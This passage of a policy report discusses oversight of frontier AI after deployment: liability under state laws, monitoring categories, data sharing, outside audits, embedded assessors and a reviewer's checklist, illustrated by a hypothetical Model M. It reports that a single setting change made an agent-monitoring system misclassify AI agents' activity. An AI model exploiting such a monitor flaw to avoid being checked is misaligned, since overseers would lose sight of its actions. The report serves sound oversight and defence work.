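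The state laws could still apply in two indirect ways. First, each lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. If Model M's developer had published its register as part of that framework, its promise to repeat the trial after a major new tool would be legally binding. So would the testing intervals that companies set voluntarily, if they put them in the framework. This gives outsiders a way to enforce good promises, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises or to keep specific ones in a separate document.

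Second, developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Model M's developer knew that uplift had reached 13 points and kept saying that the model gave novices no significant help, it could be breaking this rule. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer's internal records would matter.

A 19-day suspension would cost Model M's developer $38 million in sales, more than the fines it would risk by not acting. A first violation in New York could cost it at most $1 million, or half a day's revenue. In Europe, a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $22 million, or 11 days' revenue. A company that considered only fines might therefore prefer to risk one, although it could also lose customers over a public lawsuit.

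The biological design tool does not count as a frontier model under any of these laws, even if RAND rates it Red, because it is highly specialised. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the European duties for systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. The duty therefore falls on Model M's developer, which can restrict its own model but not the tool.

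The public will see little of what companies report. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a test in the company's framework never took place. Illinois protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously and to update them every month on the investigation.

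### No agreed standard for good monitoring

An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test it promised to run every week, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company's monitoring was "appropriate", because no agreed standard exists. In their March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues examined this problem through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. More than 250 people took part in the workshops, including developers, business users, academics and federal officials.

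They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service stays available and consistent.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with the system, and whether its output is clear and good.
- **Security:** where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether the system follows laws and rules.
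- **Large-scale impacts:** how the system affects society.

Misuse falls mostly under security, so a company can do well in the other categories and still miss it. For example, a dashboard can show fast answers and satisfied customers while someone is using Model M to plan an attack.

Participants said they lacked trusted standards for methods and tools, and often did not know what to measure or what to do when they found something unusual. They also described information sharing as immature. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the companies that build products on it share that information. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and the public databases use different criteria. According to the reviewed literature, there is also no central body to receive reports of serious flaws. Participants added that many organisations do not track violations of their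 own terms of service.

Rao and colleagues list the timing of monitoring as an open question. Participants asked how often to monitor, and whether to schedule it by dates, events or both. One paper in the review raises the question of when re-testing should stop, for instance when a developer withdraws a model or releases a better one. The release of a better model is not enough reason to stop re-testing for misuse, because people shut out of the better model may turn to weaker ones, as Anthropic's avian influenza case showed.

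The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the review included papers only up to June of that year, so the findings predate the state laws and most of the recent misuse cases. Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners found difficult but did not test any solutions. Their work is good evidence that no common practice existed in 2025, but an auditor can't use it to decide which practice to demand.

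### Who holds the information

Even a developer with excellent monitoring sees only part of what happens. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the relevant information into three kinds:

| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Which industries use the model, and how much | The company that hosts the model |
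| Application use | What people ask a particular product to do, and which tools it can use | The company that built the product |
| Impacts and incidents | Accidents, near misses, and effects on jobs or public services | Victims, public bodies, researchers and journalists |

One company may hold more than one kind of usage data. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also provides the product, so it can see both how much people use ChatGPT and what they ask. When the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on GPT-4, Duolingo received its users' data and the host processed it too, but customers may expect the host not to look at it closely. Microsoft has hosted one of Mistral's models, which adds another company to the chain. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody may hold the usage data in one place.

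Stein and colleagues want governments to link these kinds of information to each other and to specific responses. Governments can require companies to provide data, act as a neutral party between competitors, and make sure someone follows up. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, links doctors' reports about individual patients to data on whole populations, and can then add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. In healthcare, incident reporting has worked best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

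Connecting the data could raise the share of flagged orders that are malicious. Suppose DNA suppliers flag 1,000 suspicious orders a year, of which five are malicious. Model M's monitor has separately flagged the accounts of four of the five malicious customers and 1% of the 995 innocent ones. If a government body compares the two lists, it finds about 14 matches, four of them real, which raises the share of real cases from one in 200 to two in seven. But genuine biologists are likely to appear on both lists because of their work. If the monitor had flagged 10% of the innocent customers, there would be about 104 matches, and only one in 26 would be real.

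This comparison requires both companies to identify their customers to a third party, which seriously intrudes on the privacy of hundreds of innocent people. Stein and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and add that leaked data could reveal commercial secrets or help criminals. They suggest starting with less sensitive information, such as total use by industry or region. Such totals would help a government study job losses or dependence on one supplier, but they would not reveal one person planning an attack. To detect misuse, governments may do better to request narrow comparisons when two sources already have grounds for suspicion.

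The argument relies largely on analogies with other industries, where the record is mixed. Accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths in transport, but Stein and colleagues note that this happened only in high-income countries. A government without enough skilled staff could collect a lot of data and learn little from it. Such a government could start with the incident reports that the state laws now require, and check whether anyone acts on them.

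### Outside auditors

Someone also has to check whether what a developer tells the government is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private organisations audit developers' safety claims, much as accountants audit company finances. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its safeguards against misuse, its security and how it makes decisions.

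Auditors would need information that companies do not publish, such as decision records and training details, as well as access to the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. How much they would need depends on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so auditors still have to take some of the company's statements on trust.

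They also want every audit finding to work much like a dynamic safety case, listing its assumptions and expiring automatically when an important one no longer holds. An auditor could check things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, at fixed intervals. It could check other things after major events and use software to watch for changes in the model's settings.

The audit that Illinois requires is narrower, covering whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency and whether it has adequate internal controls. The auditor should notice if Model M's developer promised an annual trial and did not run one. But if the developer's framework did not mention new design tools, it could pass the audit without having checked any. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents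 on site and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The main weakness of these audits is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies or could sell such services. They know the subject well, but some of their employers would benefit if audits became compulsory.

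### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In one of them, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The assessor found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made anyone much less likely to check that activity. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an auditor who read only the written procedures would probably have missed it.

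The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask OpenAI staff how the data had been put together and request more of it, but they could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had too much material to analyze themselves in six days, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

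To do the job well, an embedded assessor needs working access to the company's systems, the people who run them, and its internal documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that serious unresolved problems go to the board. They would eventually want the worst cases to go to a government body. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessors, Anthropic on an ongoing basis.

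These assessors can see more than an auditor but depend more on the company. The company provides their computers, supervises their work and may check their notes before they leave. Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published, and so suppress an embarrassing result. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors keep control of their reports and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Assessors who work beside the same staff for months may also come to share their assumptions. If they help to design a repair, someone else should also judge whether it works.

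Both pilots concerned AI agents inside the company, so neither shows how well an embedded assessor would find failures in how a company monitors customers for misuse. The method should suit that task, since an assessor could plant test accounts, follow the alerts and see whether anyone acted on them. But the assessor would also see private conversations, and so would need the same limits on access as the developer's own investigators.

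A sensible arrangement would use both kinds of reviewer. Embedded assessors could look for hidden faults throughout the year, and an auditor from a different organisation could check whether the company had dealt with them. Few organisations are qualified for either job, so the same small group may end up reviewing most of the industry.

### A reviewer's checklist

Any reviewer with inside access, whether an auditor, an embedded assessor or a regulator, can start with the records that real monitoring leaves behind.

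| Subject | Records that show monitoring works | Signs that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A dated register with entries that staff have revised since release, and a named person for each | No changes since release, or named people who do not know they are responsible |
| Version tested | A log of the exact model, safeguards and settings behind each result | Results that give only the product's name |
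| Re-tests | Tests with current scaffolding and realistic budgets, including results that alarmed someone | The same set-up and almost the same score every time |
| Outside tools | Notes on which new tools staff examined or rejected, and why | A long list of tools with no decisions |
| Misuse alerts | Detection rates on staged misuse, and the time from each alert to a decision | Only the total number of alerts or bans |
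| Past cases | New tests or rules that staff can trace to a particular case | Investigations that always end when the account closes |
| Safeguards | Hours needed to get past each patch, with refusal rates for affected professions | Only the share of known attacks blocked |
| Restrictions | Timed drills, and written reasons for decisions to restrict the model or leave it alone | A plan that nobody has rehearsed |
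| Authority | Minutes in which senior staff received bad news and made a decision | Reviews that always conclude that no change is necessary |

The reviewer should choose which records to examine, because a developer that chooses them can leave out its failures. Suppose the staff monitoring Model M never look at 5% of the alerts that should go to a person. If the reviewer draws 60 of these alerts at random from the original log, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one that staff neglected. If staff properly reviewed all 60, the reviewer can be fairly confident that they neglect no more than about 5%. The sample gives no information about misuse that never caused an alert, so the reviewer also needs to stage some misuse and check whether it causes one.

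Another good test is to follow one outside event through the company's records. For Model M, the reviewer could start with the day the design tool became available. The specialist's notes should show when she found it and why she judged it accessible to novices. Later records should include the result of the quick check with 30 people, the decision to turn on the biology classifier, and the plan for the new trial. If the tool appeared in March and the first note dates from September, the quarterly watch failed. If someone created all the records in the week before the audit, the reviewer should doubt that the work happened when the developer claims.

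Interviews can reveal problems that the documents do not. The reviewer can ask the person on duty what they would do if tonight's automated test came back at 52%, then ask the person who would have to approve the restriction the same question. If they disagree about who can act, the written plan will probably fail in an emergency.

People outside the company can check much less, but they can compare its promises with its public record. They can see whether a promised report appeared on time, whether it covers older models and whether it identifies the version tested. They can also look for results that led the company to change something. Someone who finds a minor weakness can report it privately, note how long the company takes to reply, and later check whether the fix stops close variations as well as the original example.
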